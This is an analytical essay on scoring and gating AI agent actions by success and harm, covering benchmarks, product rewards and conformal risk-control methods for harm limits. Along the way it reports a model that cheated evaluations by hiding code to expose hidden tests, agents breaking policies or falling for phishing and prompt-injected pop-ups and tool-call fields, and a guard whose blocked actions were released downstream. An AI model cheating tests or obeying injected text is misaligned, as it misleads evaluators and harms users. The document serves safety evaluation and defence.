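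Thall and Cook's simulations suggest that correlation between efficacy and toxicity can greatly affect which dose is selected. In a scenario where the highest dose was best, their method selected it 86% of the time when the two outcomes were independent. This fell to 41% and 16% under two levels of positive association, and to 30% and 36% under negative association. They regard this as desirable caution, because either kind of association makes every dose less likely to pass the method's limits. But the marginals had not changed, so the highest dose was still the best by their ranking.

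These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Cunanan and Koopmeiners, who used the same copula with almost the same strengths of positive association. In their most similar scenario, the model with that copula selected the best dose 78% of the time under independence and 81% under the strongest association. The two studies used different priors, limits and dose scenarios, any of which might explain the gap.

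Both sets of simulations rank doses by the marginals alone, so a joint model can help only by improving the estimates of them. The simulations therefore don't test the central claim for weighing the four outcomes together. Cunanan and Koopmeiners acknowledge that another decision rule might give different results, but they think this is unlikely because the data contain so little information about the correlation.

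If k is not zero, a gate that assumes independence gets the score wrong by k times the covariance. With k = −30, it gives both repairs 3 − 30 × 0.08 = 0.6, although A should score 3 and B should score 0. If the error is about the same for every option, the ranking does not change. Assuming similar errors may be reasonable for several doses of one drug, and the subgroup design makes this assumption when it scores the four outcomes but models efficacy and toxicity as independent. The assumption is less reasonable for an agent choosing between methods as different as A and B, whose covariances have opposite signs.

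### When harm counts only against successes

A scoring rule can make the penalty for harm depend on task success, which its designers may not have intended. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du et al., 2026) tests personal-assistant agents on 134 cases, twelve of which concern safety. In one safety case, the agent has to tell fellow travelers about a flight change without revealing the medical and legal appointments in the same calendar. A run earns between 0 and 1 for completing the task, then loses a set amount for each violation that an audit finds in files, logs, sent emails and other records. The total can't fall below 0, so violations don't lower the score of a run that earned 0 for the task.

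Without that floor, the rule would be additive, because a violation would lower the score by the same amount in every run. With the floor, harm carries no penalty in a run that earns nothing for completion. If d is the deduction for a violation, and is at most 1, then a = 1, b = 0, u = 1 − d and k = −d. The whole penalty for harm depends on the joint probability. Repair A would score 0.8 even though it corrupts invoices in a tenth of cases, while B would score 0.75 with a deduction of 0.5.

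Dose-finding trials can have the same problem. *Risk–benefit trade-offs and precision utilities in phase I-II clinical trials* describes adding an efficacy score to a toxicity score, but also mentions multiplying them in some settings. If a patient who doesn't respond gets an efficacy score of 0, the product is 0 with or without toxicity.

Long and colleagues' rule reduces the reward for unsafe side effects even when the agent completes the task, as they intend. The same values would be dangerous in a gate, because an action with a 5% chance of harmless success and a 95% chance of harmful failure would have a positive score.

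The benchmark's averages are also hard to interpret. Kimi-K2.7-Code had the highest overall score, 76.0, but only 51.3 on the safety cases, where GLM-5.1 scored 59.5. Kimi's lower safety score could come from more violations or from fewer completed tasks.

### Who sets the values

Critics object that nobody knows the right numbers. The standard way to obtain them is to ask people which gambles they would accept. Suppose a repair will either succeed harmlessly or fail and cause harm. If the staff are indifferent between attempting it and leaving the job broken when the chance of harm is 1 in 6, then b is 50, because 5/6 × 10 equals 1/6 × 50.

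A similar question about harmful success gives u. An answer of 1 in 5 means u is −40, 1 in 6 means −50, and 1 in 8 means −70. Whether u implies no interaction or a success that spreads the damage therefore depends on whether someone says 1 in 5 or 1 in 8, and few people can judge their own preferences that finely.

People can reject a score built from their own answers, even when they answered carefully. Hall and colleagues worked with doctors on a trial for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They first drew trade-off curves like those of Thall and Cook, on which every point should be equally desirable. But when asked to compare two points on the same curve, the doctors strongly preferred the one with higher efficacy. The doctors also disagreed with the curves produced by the four-outcome scores, but this time they strongly preferred the points with less toxicity. Their answers may have been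 accurate for the combinations they considered, but the curves extended those answers to many other combinations.

Hall and colleagues attribute part of this to four-outcome scores ignoring uncertainty about the probabilities. For a given toxicity rate, a dose known to be 75% effective scores the same as one equally likely to be 50% or 100% effective. They propose curved utilities in which falling short of a reference level counts more than exceeding it. In one simulated scenario, their method found the best dose 55% of the time, compared with 29% for four-outcome scoring, but in another it did worse, at 31% against 39%. For a single action, the four-outcome score seems right, since an even chance of no risk or a 20% risk is a 10% risk overall. Uncertainty matters more when the staff approve a script for repeated use, because a bad estimate then applies to every run.

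Defenders can reply that the staff often need less precision than these questions suggest. To choose between A and B, they need only the sign of k, which they can find by saying which of the two coin flips they prefer. To decide whether B is better than doing nothing, they need only know whether u is above −70. The paper on the subgroup design recommends that a group of clinicians agree on the scores, or that the researchers test how much the result depends on them. It adds that slight changes to the scores are unlikely to alter the conclusion much if the order of the four outcomes stays the same.

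Staff who can't agree on how heavily to weigh harm could also set a maximum rate of harm across all approved actions and raise b until the gate meets it. *Utility based approach in individualized optimal dose selection using machine learning methods* mentions a similar approach, adjusting the weight on toxicity until its rate in the population meets a chosen level. The staff would still have to defend the maximum they chose, as they would the limits in a dual-threshold gate.

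### When one harm dominates the sum

Very large harms cause a different problem. Suppose the staff rate the harm of leaking the whole customer database at 100,000. A repair with an 80% chance of success is then worth approving only if the chance of a leak is below about 8 in 100,000. Few estimates for a single action are that precise, so the gate will either block almost everything or depend on an unreliable estimate.

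The joint probability also matters much less. If a leak only cancels the value of the repair, k is −10, which is negligible next to the leak's harm of 100,000. If a successful repair made the leak a tenth worse, k would be about −10,000, and the joint probability would matter again. The staff should therefore ask whether success changes the size of a grave harm, since the value of the task itself hardly matters.

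A practical remedy is to keep a separate limit for grave harms and weigh the outcomes of the actions that stay within it. Trial designers do something similar. Thall and Cook's Pentostatin design generally excludes a dose if the data leave too little chance that its efficacy is above 20% or that its toxicity is below 40%, then ranks the rest. Tian and colleagues describe a score with an extra penalty for doses whose toxicity exceeds the placebo's by more than a set margin. An infinite penalty makes that margin a strict limit.

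Hall and colleagues consider such limits ad hoc and would rather build the ethical concerns into the utilities. Their simulations show the risk of removing the limits too early. When they replaced the separate limits in a four-outcome design with a single minimum for the total score, the design more often selected highly toxic doses. In one scenario, it more often selected a dose that was toxic for 51% of patients, because high efficacy made up for the toxicity in the score.

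## The case for counting only harmless success

A score that gives credit only for harmless success does not let success make up for harm. It values harmless success at 1 and the other three outcomes at 0, so k = −1. Its expected value is P(S) − P(S and H), which is 0.8 for repair A and 0.7 for repair B.

Defenders of counting only harmless success think it matches what people want from an agent. Staff who ask an agent to fix a billing job don't want a fix that depends on a stolen password, so they have no reason to work out what such a fix is worth. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), a method for adjusting a chatbot's prompts, similarly multiplies a safety score by a quality score so that better quality can't compensate for poor safety.

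### One limit in place of two

Suppose a gate approves an action when the probability of harmless success is at least t. For any approved action, P(S) is then at least t, and P(H) is at most 1 − t because a harmful run is never a harmless success. One threshold therefore limits harm and sets a minimum for success, while the dual-threshold rule uses two. The gate can also separate the two repairs, since A passes and B fails when t = 0.75.

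The drawback is that this rule can't limit harm more tightly than it limits failure. To guarantee that P(H) is at most 15%, the staff need t = 0.85, which blocks repair A even though its P(H) is only 10%. To keep harm below one in a thousand, they would have to require harmless success 99.9% of the time, and few agents are that reliable on difficult tasks.

The rule also helps when an agent chooses among several plans. Ranking them by the probability of harmless success instead of P(S) removes the advantage of harmful shortcuts, but only if the estimator detects the harm. Otherwise, the shortcut's estimated probability of harmless success is close to 1, and the shortcut still ranks first.

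### Completion under policy

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call their version of the rule "completion under policy". Their benchmark has 375 tasks for web agents in three business applications, with 3,057 policies attached, such as asking the user before deleting a customer record. If C is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and V is the number of policy violations, then

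completion under policy = C if V = 0, and 0 otherwise

The average score over all tasks estimates the probability of harmless success, if any policy violation counts as harm. Three open-source agents that used GPT-4o completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without violating a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. These agents are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

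The comparison between the agents is still useful. WebVoyager completed 12.8% of the tasks, and 10.3% without breaking a policy, so about a fifth of its completions broke one, compared with about two-fifths for the other two agents. Levy and colleagues explain that it seldom got far enough for the policies to apply. A company that chose the agent with the lowest share of harmful successes would have picked the weakest one, whereas completion under policy ranks it last. Levy and colleagues say the measure penalizes excessive caution as well as recklessness, because an agent that refuses everything scores zero.

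The measure also treats all violations alike, so a missed confirmation lowers the score as much as a data leak. And the score depends on how many policies the evaluators wrote. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. An agent that follows each policy 90% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all five policies on a task only 59% of the time.

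In RoboRisk, the benchmark Zhu and colleagues built to test their robot gate, LEASH, harm similarly takes precedence over completion. A harmless run is either a "safe success" or "safe incomplete". But in 29 of the 92 simulated tasks, the instruction itself is dangerous, such as putting a phone in water, and every harmless run counts as a safe success. A robot that never moved would therefore have a safe success rate of 32%.

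The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm on a smaller set of tasks and had a safe success rate of 28.2%, but all of its safe successes came from the two categories where the right response was to refuse or stop.

### Three time horizons for one model

The choice of label can change a headline result by more than a factor of twenty. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

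METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. Sol, for example, hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. A run that passes this way is a harmful success in the sense that the agent exceeded its authorization, although the only damage is to the test.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Probability it uses |
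|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | P(S and no H) |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | P(S given no H) |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | P(S) |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which amounts to counting only harmless success. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this method gives Sol an estimate of 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Discarding the cheating runs instead left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

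How to score a cheating run depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that wants working code should count it as a failure, because the agent didn't solve the problem. But a safety team that wants to know what the model can do could underestimate its abilities by scoring the run that way, since the model might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had been closed. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

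### Training on the product

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to training. They developed SCOPE, an agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, from the open model Qwen3.5-9B. They created hazardous tasks by adding a danger, such as a fake dialog box or a phishing copy of a website, to ordinary tasks. They left the user's goal and the program that checks the result unchanged, and made sure the agent could still complete each task safely.

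The completion score, r_c, is between 0 and 1. The safety score, r_s, is 1 if the agent triggers no hazard at any step and 0 otherwise. The reward is the product:

r = r_c × r_s

A detector checks for the hazard after every step, so an agent can't trigger the hazard, restore the screen, and still earn the reward. An agent that gives up loses the completion score, and one that finishes unsafely gets nothing.

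Kang and colleagues used this rule to select training examples. From 914 hazardous tasks, they kept 460 runs in which the agent recognized the danger and completed the task safely. They added 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks and 81 refusals, then trained the model to imitate all of them. Afterwards they used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, but only on ordinary tasks. The results therefore don't show how an agent would behave if it learned from the product reward directly.

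| Model or training data | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe completions | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds of example | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |
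| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 5.0% |

SCOPE avoided far more attacks than any other model tested, although several others completed more tasks. But most of its advantage in avoiding attacks came from the refusals. Adding the safe completions to the ordinary tasks raised avoidance by only about 6 points, and then adding the 81 refusals raised it by another 53.

The safe completions may have helped the agent stay useful. When Kang and colleagues replaced them with more refusals, avoidance hardly changed but task completion fell by 6.5 points, or about 23 of the 361 tasks. Removing them without a replacement lowered completion by only 1.2 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

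Neither column measures harmless success, although that was the project's aim. The two percentages are separate marginals from different benchmarks. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can avoid an attack by working around it, refusing the task or failing, which means an agent that did nothing would avoid every attack.

### Two kinds of failure with the same zero

The product reward gives 0 both to an agent that stops harmlessly and to one that fails and corrupts a database. It also gives 0 whether an agent complies with a harmful request or refuses it, so an agent can't learn to refuse from it. Kang and colleagues therefore teach refusals through separate examples.

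Their reinforcement learning method runs each task eight times and compares each run's reward with the group's average. Suppose developers used the product reward with this method on a hazardous task, and the eight runs ended as follows.

| Outcome | Runs | Product reward | Relative to average | Reward with −1 for harm | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless success | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +1.375 |
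| Harmless stop | 3 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Harmful failure | 4 | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.625 |

Under the product reward, training discourages the harmless stops exactly as much as the harmful failures. If none of the eight runs had succeeded harmlessly, all rewards would be 0 and the method would discard the whole group, so the agent would learn nothing from four harmful failures.

The same problem occurs within a run. Once the agent has triggered a hazard, its reward is 0 whatever it does next, so it gains nothing by stopping, repairing the damage or telling the user.

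An evaluation that reports only harmless success can also miss a reduction in harm. *OSGuard* compared runs of 45 tasks with and without a guard that reviewed each action. If the guard blocked an action, the agent could revise it up to twice before the run ended. Harmless success was 62.2% in both conditions, so the guard made no difference by this measure. But harmful success fell from 37.8% without the guard to 33.3% with it, and the remaining 4.4% of guarded runs ended because the guard rejected every revision.

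The guard made one harmful success harmless and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been a harmless success. Two fewer harmful runs out of 45 could be luck, and someone who depended on the halted task might not consider the guard an improvement. Still, the score for harmless success would have stayed the same even if the guard had halted all the other harmful runs.

LEASH shows the same problem on a larger scale. In 276 simulated runs with GPT-6 Astra as the robot's planner, it reduced harmful runs from 31 to 0. Safe successes rose only from 218 to 223, while harmless incomplete runs rose from 27 to 53, so the safe success rate does not reflect most of the improvement in safety. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the harm rate as their main measure and reporting safe success beside it.

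### Reporting or penalizing harm separately

Defenders of harmless success as the target can still report all four combinations of success and harm. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) record for each risky run whether the agent met the goal and whether it did something the user had not agreed to. They work for Wajo, which makes Fo, one of the assistants they tested. Readers can estimate how often each combination occurred from the published rates, although the denominators differ slightly because they exclude runs the graders could not settle.

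| | Fo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GLM 5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless success | 85% | 66% | 48% |
| Harmful success | 3% | 16% | 29% |
| Harmful failure | 3% | 9% | 12% |
| Harmless failure | 9% | 9% | 11% |

Fo's harmless success rate is 19 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5's almost entirely because Fo causes harm less often, since both fail harmlessly in about 9% of runs. If all of Opus's harmful runs had been harmless failures instead, its harmless success rate would still be 66%, but it would be a much safer agent.

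Developers can add a penalty for harm during training. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains agents to search the web, gives a negative score to unsafe output and a helpfulness score to safe output. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) gives each run +1 if it is safe and −1 if it is unsafe, and combines this with a reward for usefulness. To choose the size of the penalty, developers have to put a value on harm, as they do with the four-outcome score. The product reward was supposed to avoid this.

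A penalty can also encourage an agent to abandon hard tasks. *AgentSafeEvo* warns that an agent trained only for safety may reject a whole task when it should ignore only the harmful part. Suppose an attempt at a hard task has a 30% chance of harmless success, a 10% chance of harmful success, a 20% chance of harmful failure and a 40% chance of harmless failure. Giving up at the start earns 0 under each of these rewards.

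| Reward | Expected reward for an attempt |
|---|---|
| Completion alone | 0.40 |
| Product of completion and no harm | 0.30 |
| Completion, minus 1 for harm | 0.10 |
| Completion, minus 2 for harm | −0.20 |
| Minus 1 for harm, nothing for completion | −0.30 |

The product reward favors an attempt if there is any chance of harmless success, however likely harm is. It favors stopping only if the agent has partial credit to lose. For example, an agent with a score of 0.5 for safely finishing half the task should stop if its chance of finishing the rest harmlessly is below one half. With a penalty of c for harm, the agent should give up from the start whenever c × P(H) is greater than P(S). Adding AgentSafeEvo's safety reward to a completion score between 0 and 1 would be like setting c = 2, because the safety reward is 2 points higher for a safe run than for an unsafe one.

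Giving up is a mistake when a task has a safe route, as all of SCOPE's hazardous tasks do. The product reward suits these tasks because it favors trying. An agent that hasn't yet found the safe route will often cause harm, and a large penalty for that harm may teach it to give up before it finds the route. When a task has no safe route, the agent should give up, and it needs either a penalty or separate refusal examples to learn to do so.

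Developers can check for excessive caution by pairing each risky task with a control in which acting is right. An agent that had learned to give up would fail many of these controls, even if it never caused harm. Olieslagers and colleagues create such pairs by changing one detail, such as whether the user says yes or no when the assistant asks to send a message. Fo passed 91% of its control runs, compared with 94% to 95% for the three models with only basic instructions.

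## The case for statistical guarantees on several risks at once

A gate that relies on estimated probabilities can make bad decisions when the estimates are wrong. If a model puts P(H) at 1% when the true figure is 10%, a harm limit and a weighted sum will both approve too many actions. Statistical calibration doesn't require the gate's harm score to be accurate, or even to be a probability. The staff collect past actions with known outcomes, check how each possible setting of the gate would have performed on them, and keep only the settings that pass a test. A poor score makes the gate block more actions, but the limit still holds as long as future actions resemble the past ones.

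The past actions form the calibration set. They must include actions that the gate would have blocked, so someone has to run those in a sandbox or judge what they would have done. The resulting guarantees are finite-sample, so they hold for the number of actions the staff have, not just in the limit of infinite data.

### One threshold and one limit

Conformal risk control suits a gate with a single threshold. The gate gives each action a risk score and approves it if the score is at most τ. The loss is 1 if the gate approves an action that causes harm, and 0 otherwise. Raising τ can only add approvals, so the loss never falls as τ rises, and the method relies on this. With n calibration actions and a limit α, the gate uses the highest τ for which

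(approved harmful actions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 calibration actions and a limit of 5%, the gate may approve at most nine harmful ones. The probability that the next action is both approved and harmful is then at most 5%.

The guarantee holds if the calibration actions and the next action are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but successive steps of one run usually aren't.

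Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. If the staff also knew the outcome of the next action, they could choose the highest threshold with an average loss of at most 5% over all 200 actions. The next action is equally likely to be any of the 200, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most 5%. The real threshold can't be higher than that one, because the added 1 in the formula treats the next action as approved and harmful. A lower threshold can't increase the loss, so the real gate's expected loss is also at most 5%.

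The added 1 also means that a limit of 5% requires at least 19 calibration actions, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the staff might have drawn. In the example, if no two scores are equal and harm is common enough for the limit to matter, the gate's true rate exceeds 5% for nearly half of the possible calibration sets, usually by one or two percentage points. A company that calibrates only once may want more assurance about the one set it draws.

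### Testing every setting of the gate

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of the chosen setting is within its limit. The staff choose δ beforehand, often 10%. The method also works for gates with several thresholds and for losses that rise and fall as a threshold moves.

Take a dual-threshold gate. The staff pick ten values for the success limit s and ten for the harm limit h, which gives a grid of 100 settings. For each setting, they state a null hypothesis that its true risk exceeds the limit. They then calculate a p-value, a number that is unlikely to be small if the null hypothesis is true. More exactly, the chance that it is at most u is then at most u. A simple p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality and applies when the observed risk is below the limit:

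p = exp(−2n × (limit − observed risk)²)

Suppose the limit on harm is 5% and a setting approved harmful actions in 1% of the calibration cases. The p-value is exp(−3.2), or about 0.04, with 1,000 calibration cases, and about 0.002 with 2,000.

Because the staff test 100 settings, some bad ones may pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings, so a setting passes only if its p-value is at most 0.1 / 100 = 0.001. The staff then need about 2,160 actions, so even 2,000 are too few. Each tenfold increase in the number of settings requires only about 720 more actions here.

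Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary for rare harms because it allows for far more random variation than a rare event has. For yes-or-no losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the exact binomial probability instead. With this method, one harmful approval in 100 actions gives a p-value of about 0.04, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for ten in 1,000. The binomial p-value for ten in 1,000 is far below one in a billion. A company that rejects these methods because they seem to need too much data may have used the wrong p-value.

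With the correction, the probability that all certified settings meet their limits is at least 90%, so the staff can use the same data to pick whichever of them approved the most successful actions. If they can order the settings beforehand, say from most to least cautious, they can skip the division and test each setting in that order at the full 10%, stopping at the first one that fails. This is called fixed sequence testing.

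### Adding a second limit

To limit two risks, the staff change the null hypothesis to "at least one of the two risks exceeds its limit". They calculate a p-value for each risk and use the larger one. Suppose they also require that at most 30% of proposals end without an approved success, and observe 24% in 1,000 actions. The Hoeffding p-value is about 0.0007 for this risk and 0.04 for harm, so the setting's p-value is 0.04.

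If the null hypothesis is true, at least one of the two p-values belongs to a risk that is too high. The larger p-value can be small only if the p-value for that risk is also small, which is unlikely. This argument doesn't depend on how success and harm are related, so the guarantee holds whether they occur together, exclude each other or are independent.

The relation between success and harm determines whether any setting of the gate can meet both limits. Suppose the staff want approved harm in at most 2% of proposals and approved success in at least 75%. Of 100 proposed repairs with the same mix of outcomes as repair A, 80 would succeed harmlessly and ten would fail and cause harm. A perfect gate would block the ten harmful repairs and keep all 80 successes. Of 100 with the same mix as repair B, 70 would succeed harmlessly and ten would succeed and cause harm. Any gate would have to approve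 at least five harmful repairs to reach 75 successes, which would exceed the 2% limit on harm.

Every approved success is either harmless or an approved harm, which gives a general test. Two limits are compatible only if

required success ≤ P(S and no H) + limit on harm

The right-hand side is 0.82 for the first set, 0.72 for the second, and 0.74 if success and harm are independent. The staff don't have to know the joint probability beforehand. If their limits are incompatible, the tests will usually certify nothing. But that can also happen because the calibration set is too small or the scores are poor, so the staff should check the share of harmless successes in their data before blaming either one.

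The staff can also limit the joint probability of success and harm by setting the loss to 1 when the gate approves an action that succeeds and causes harm, and 0 otherwise. Learn-then-test accepts any loss between 0 and 1, so the staff could also rescale their values for the four outcomes to that range and limit the expected loss.

### Getting more from the same data

In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) split the calibration data to reduce the penalty for testing large grids. They use the first part to find the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on every measure, and order these settings by estimated p-value, smallest first. They then test the settings in that order on the second part, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure, so the method certifies nothing if the first setting fails.

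Pareto testing was evaluated on a text classifier with 6,480 combinations of three computing shortcuts. The goal was to find the combination that used the least computation while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit. Pareto testing found settings that used less computation than those found by the other methods with a guarantee. Picking the best-looking setting without any correction broke the accuracy limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time.

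In the harm example above, a Bonferroni correction for 6,480 settings would require about 3,460 actions with Hoeffding p-values. Fixed-sequence testing would require about 720 actions, plus those used to find the order.

Joshi and colleagues avoid the grid, but only for a chain of filters. An agent's gate might first block actions with a high harm score and then send uncertain ones to a person. The staff limit the expected loss from each kind of intervention. As a threshold rises, its own loss moves in only one direction, so the method can set the thresholds one at a time, in order. It tightens the limits slightly to allow for the finite data. If the data are exchangeable and the limits are achievable, every expected loss stays within its limit. A version without the tightening can exceed the limits by any amount.

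When used as a gate, MultiRisk guarantees a ceiling on the losses from blocking and escalating actions. It minimizes the harm from approved actions but doesn't guarantee a ceiling on it, though many people would expect the reverse. Staff who care most about avoiding interruptions might want this, but a security team would not.

### A calibrated gate for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed tap, swipe or text entry a risk score based on the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the action. Conformal risk control sets a threshold for this score. A second model, the Diagnostician, reviews the actions above the threshold and recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping. The system fixes the user's goal at the start and treats all text on the screen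 as untrusted, so that a malicious pop-up can't change the goal.

With a 5% limit on harm, the Guardian approved 89.95% of 1,075 held-out steps, and the approved harmful steps made up 2.42% of all steps. In another experiment at the same threshold, with the Diagnostician included, the system executed 93.30% of steps and the harm rate rose to 5.67%, probably because the Diagnostician released some of the steps the Guardian had rejected. If both results describe the same 1,075 steps, the system executed 36 more of them, and 35 of those were harmful. The guarantee covers only the Guardian's threshold, so if anything downstream can release a blocked action, calibration has to cover the whole system.

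Feng and colleagues also tested CORA on 150 hand-written harmful tasks, which they kept separate from the calibration data. It executed 79.8% of the steps, and 4.37% of all steps were both executed and harmful. They call the 79.8% a "goal achievement rate", but it counts executed steps, not completed goals. The guarantee doesn't extend to these tasks because they come from a different source. On 20 harmless tasks, the agent completed eight with CORA and six without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CORA limits only harm, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum success rate.

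### Three different harm rates

Feng and colleagues say a 1% limit means that, on average, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. However, their formula divides by all proposals, including those the gate blocks. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and a strict gate approves 200 of them, ten of which cause harm, the formula gives a rate of 1%, but 5% of the approved actions are harmful.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
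|---|---|---|
| Harm among all proposals | P(approved and H) | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| Harm among executed actions | P(H given approved) | 10 / 200 = 5% |
| Harm for this action | P(H given what is known about this action) | anywhere from 0% to 100% |

The harm rate among executed actions equals the harm rate among all proposals divided by the share of proposals approved. The Guardian approved about 90% of steps, so its two rates are close, at 2.7% of executed actions and 2.4% of all proposals. Because the approved share can't exceed 100%, the rate among executed actions can never be lower than the rate among all proposals. But for GPT-5 without a gate, Feng and colleagues report harm in 0.40% of all steps and 0.34% of executed steps, so at least one of these figures doesn't follow their definitions.

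Users who ask how risky the agent is probably want to know what share of its executed actions cause harm. The simple conformal rule can't limit this share directly, because a lower threshold can raise it. If the gate blocks 100 more harmless actions in the example, the share doubles to 10%. Learn-then-test can limit it. Angelopoulos and colleagues used learn-then-test to limit the error rate of an image classifier that may decline to answer, counting errors only among the answers it gave at each setting. Strict settings leave fewer answers to count, and they dropped any setting with fewer than 25.

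None of these methods limits the harm for one particular action. A gate could satisfy a 2% limit on executed harm and still approve the earlier build command every time, though the command is destructive in two projects out of a hundred. The upper bound from Bengio and colleagues applies to each action, but it requires one of the candidate theories of the world to be true. Calibration doesn't require this assumption, but it limits only the average harm.

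### Separate limits for separate risks

Averages are more useful when they cover a narrower group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tool calls, the structured commands that agents send to other software. For example, a call to pay an invoice contains an amount and an account number. The amount may properly come from an email, but hidden text in that email should not be able to change the account. The paper assigns each field of a call a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content, and sets a separate limit and threshold for each role.

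A field counts as violated if untrusted text changed its value against the user's intent. The risk score compares the value with the untrusted text and the user's request, and is higher when the value is closer to the untrusted text. For each role, the conformal formula sets the highest permitted score. If a field's score exceeds that limit, the system restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise stops or escalates.

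A single limit for all fields can hide a high violation rate in a rare role. If a share p of the fields has a given role and the overall limit is α, the violation rate in that role can be as high as α / p. Targets made up about 12% of the fields in these tests, so an overall limit of 1% would allow violations in about 8% of target fields. On one benchmark, an overall limit of 10% let through every attacked target field, while the total violation rate was 2.9%.

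With a 1% limit for targets, the role-specific thresholds kept violations between 0.0% and 0.3% across six language models, while violations reached as much as 21.2% for gates with a single threshold. However, usefulness was low with the role-specific thresholds, between 9.4% and 14.9% on the researchers' measure. These results are optimistic because the score in this comparison had access to the attacker's text, which a real gate would not have.

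The method needs enough examples of each role. With n fields, the strictest limit it can certify is 1 / (n + 1). The calibration sets had 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough for a limit of 1%. They had at most 22 credential fields, so the strictest limit for that role averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore pool such roles with other high-risk ones. Pooling makes n large enough, but violations in the rarest role can still go unnoticed, as they can under an overall limit.

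The limits also depend on how often attacks occur. In the benchmarks, attackers targeted roughly 85% to 94% of the target fields. If they targeted only 1% of fields in real use, a gate could let every attack through and still satisfy a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues also describe a guarantee for attacked fields alone, which avoids this problem and is the one a security team should ask for.

### Limits that no gate can meet

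Some limits are out of reach however much data the staff collect. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much any method has to block. Suppose a share μ of an agent's proposals would cause harm, and the staff want harm in at most a share α of executed actions, with α below μ. Even if every blocked action is harmful, the gate must block at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

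of the proposals. For μ = 10% and α = 2%, this is 8.2%. If harm occurs only in failures, as with repair A, blocking these actions costs no successes. If it occurs only in successes, as with repair B, the success rate falls from 80% to 71.8% even with a perfect gate.

Real gates have to block more actions than a perfect gate would, because their scores don't fully separate harmful actions from harmless ones. If 10% of proposed actions are harmful and the score is unrelated to harm, 10% of the executed actions will be harmful no matter how many the gate blocks. The gate can then meet a limit below 10% only by blocking everything.

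Kotte tested these limits on language models that extracted names, answered questions and did similar text tasks, so the results concern wrong answers, not harmful actions. One model had a 24% error rate on a name-extraction task and would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a 10% limit. A smaller model with a 42% error rate would have to withhold at least 35.6%. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, with limits of up to 20%. The most successful of three statistical tests certified only 80.

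An agent's harm rate is often much lower than these error rates, so a gate may need to block only a small share of proposals. The lack of data is then a bigger obstacle. If 1% of proposals cause harm and the limit is 0.1%, the gate has to block at least about 0.9% of them. But to certify one setting with 90% confidence, the staff would need about 2,300 approved actions, all harmless.

### When conditions change

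The guarantees no longer apply when new actions differ from the calibration actions. Kotte calibrated models on one dataset and applied the thresholds to another where the base error rate was above the limit. The thresholds failed to keep errors within the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each observed outcome failed just as often at all seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried. A stricter monitor, which requires the outcome of every case, certified none of the 16. Adjustment worked better when conditions changed gradually, and in one test it cut violations from 60% to 4%.

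For an agent, adjustment also requires someone to notice harm soon after it happens, and often no one does. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to calibration actions from the apps that people use most after deployment. They don't claim that the original guarantee still holds after this reweighting without further assumptions. Rahman and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed under eight changed conditions, including new tools and attacks, and the role limits held in all eight. They describe this as an observed result and reserve the word "certificate" for cases where the data are exchangeable or the staff have recalibrated.

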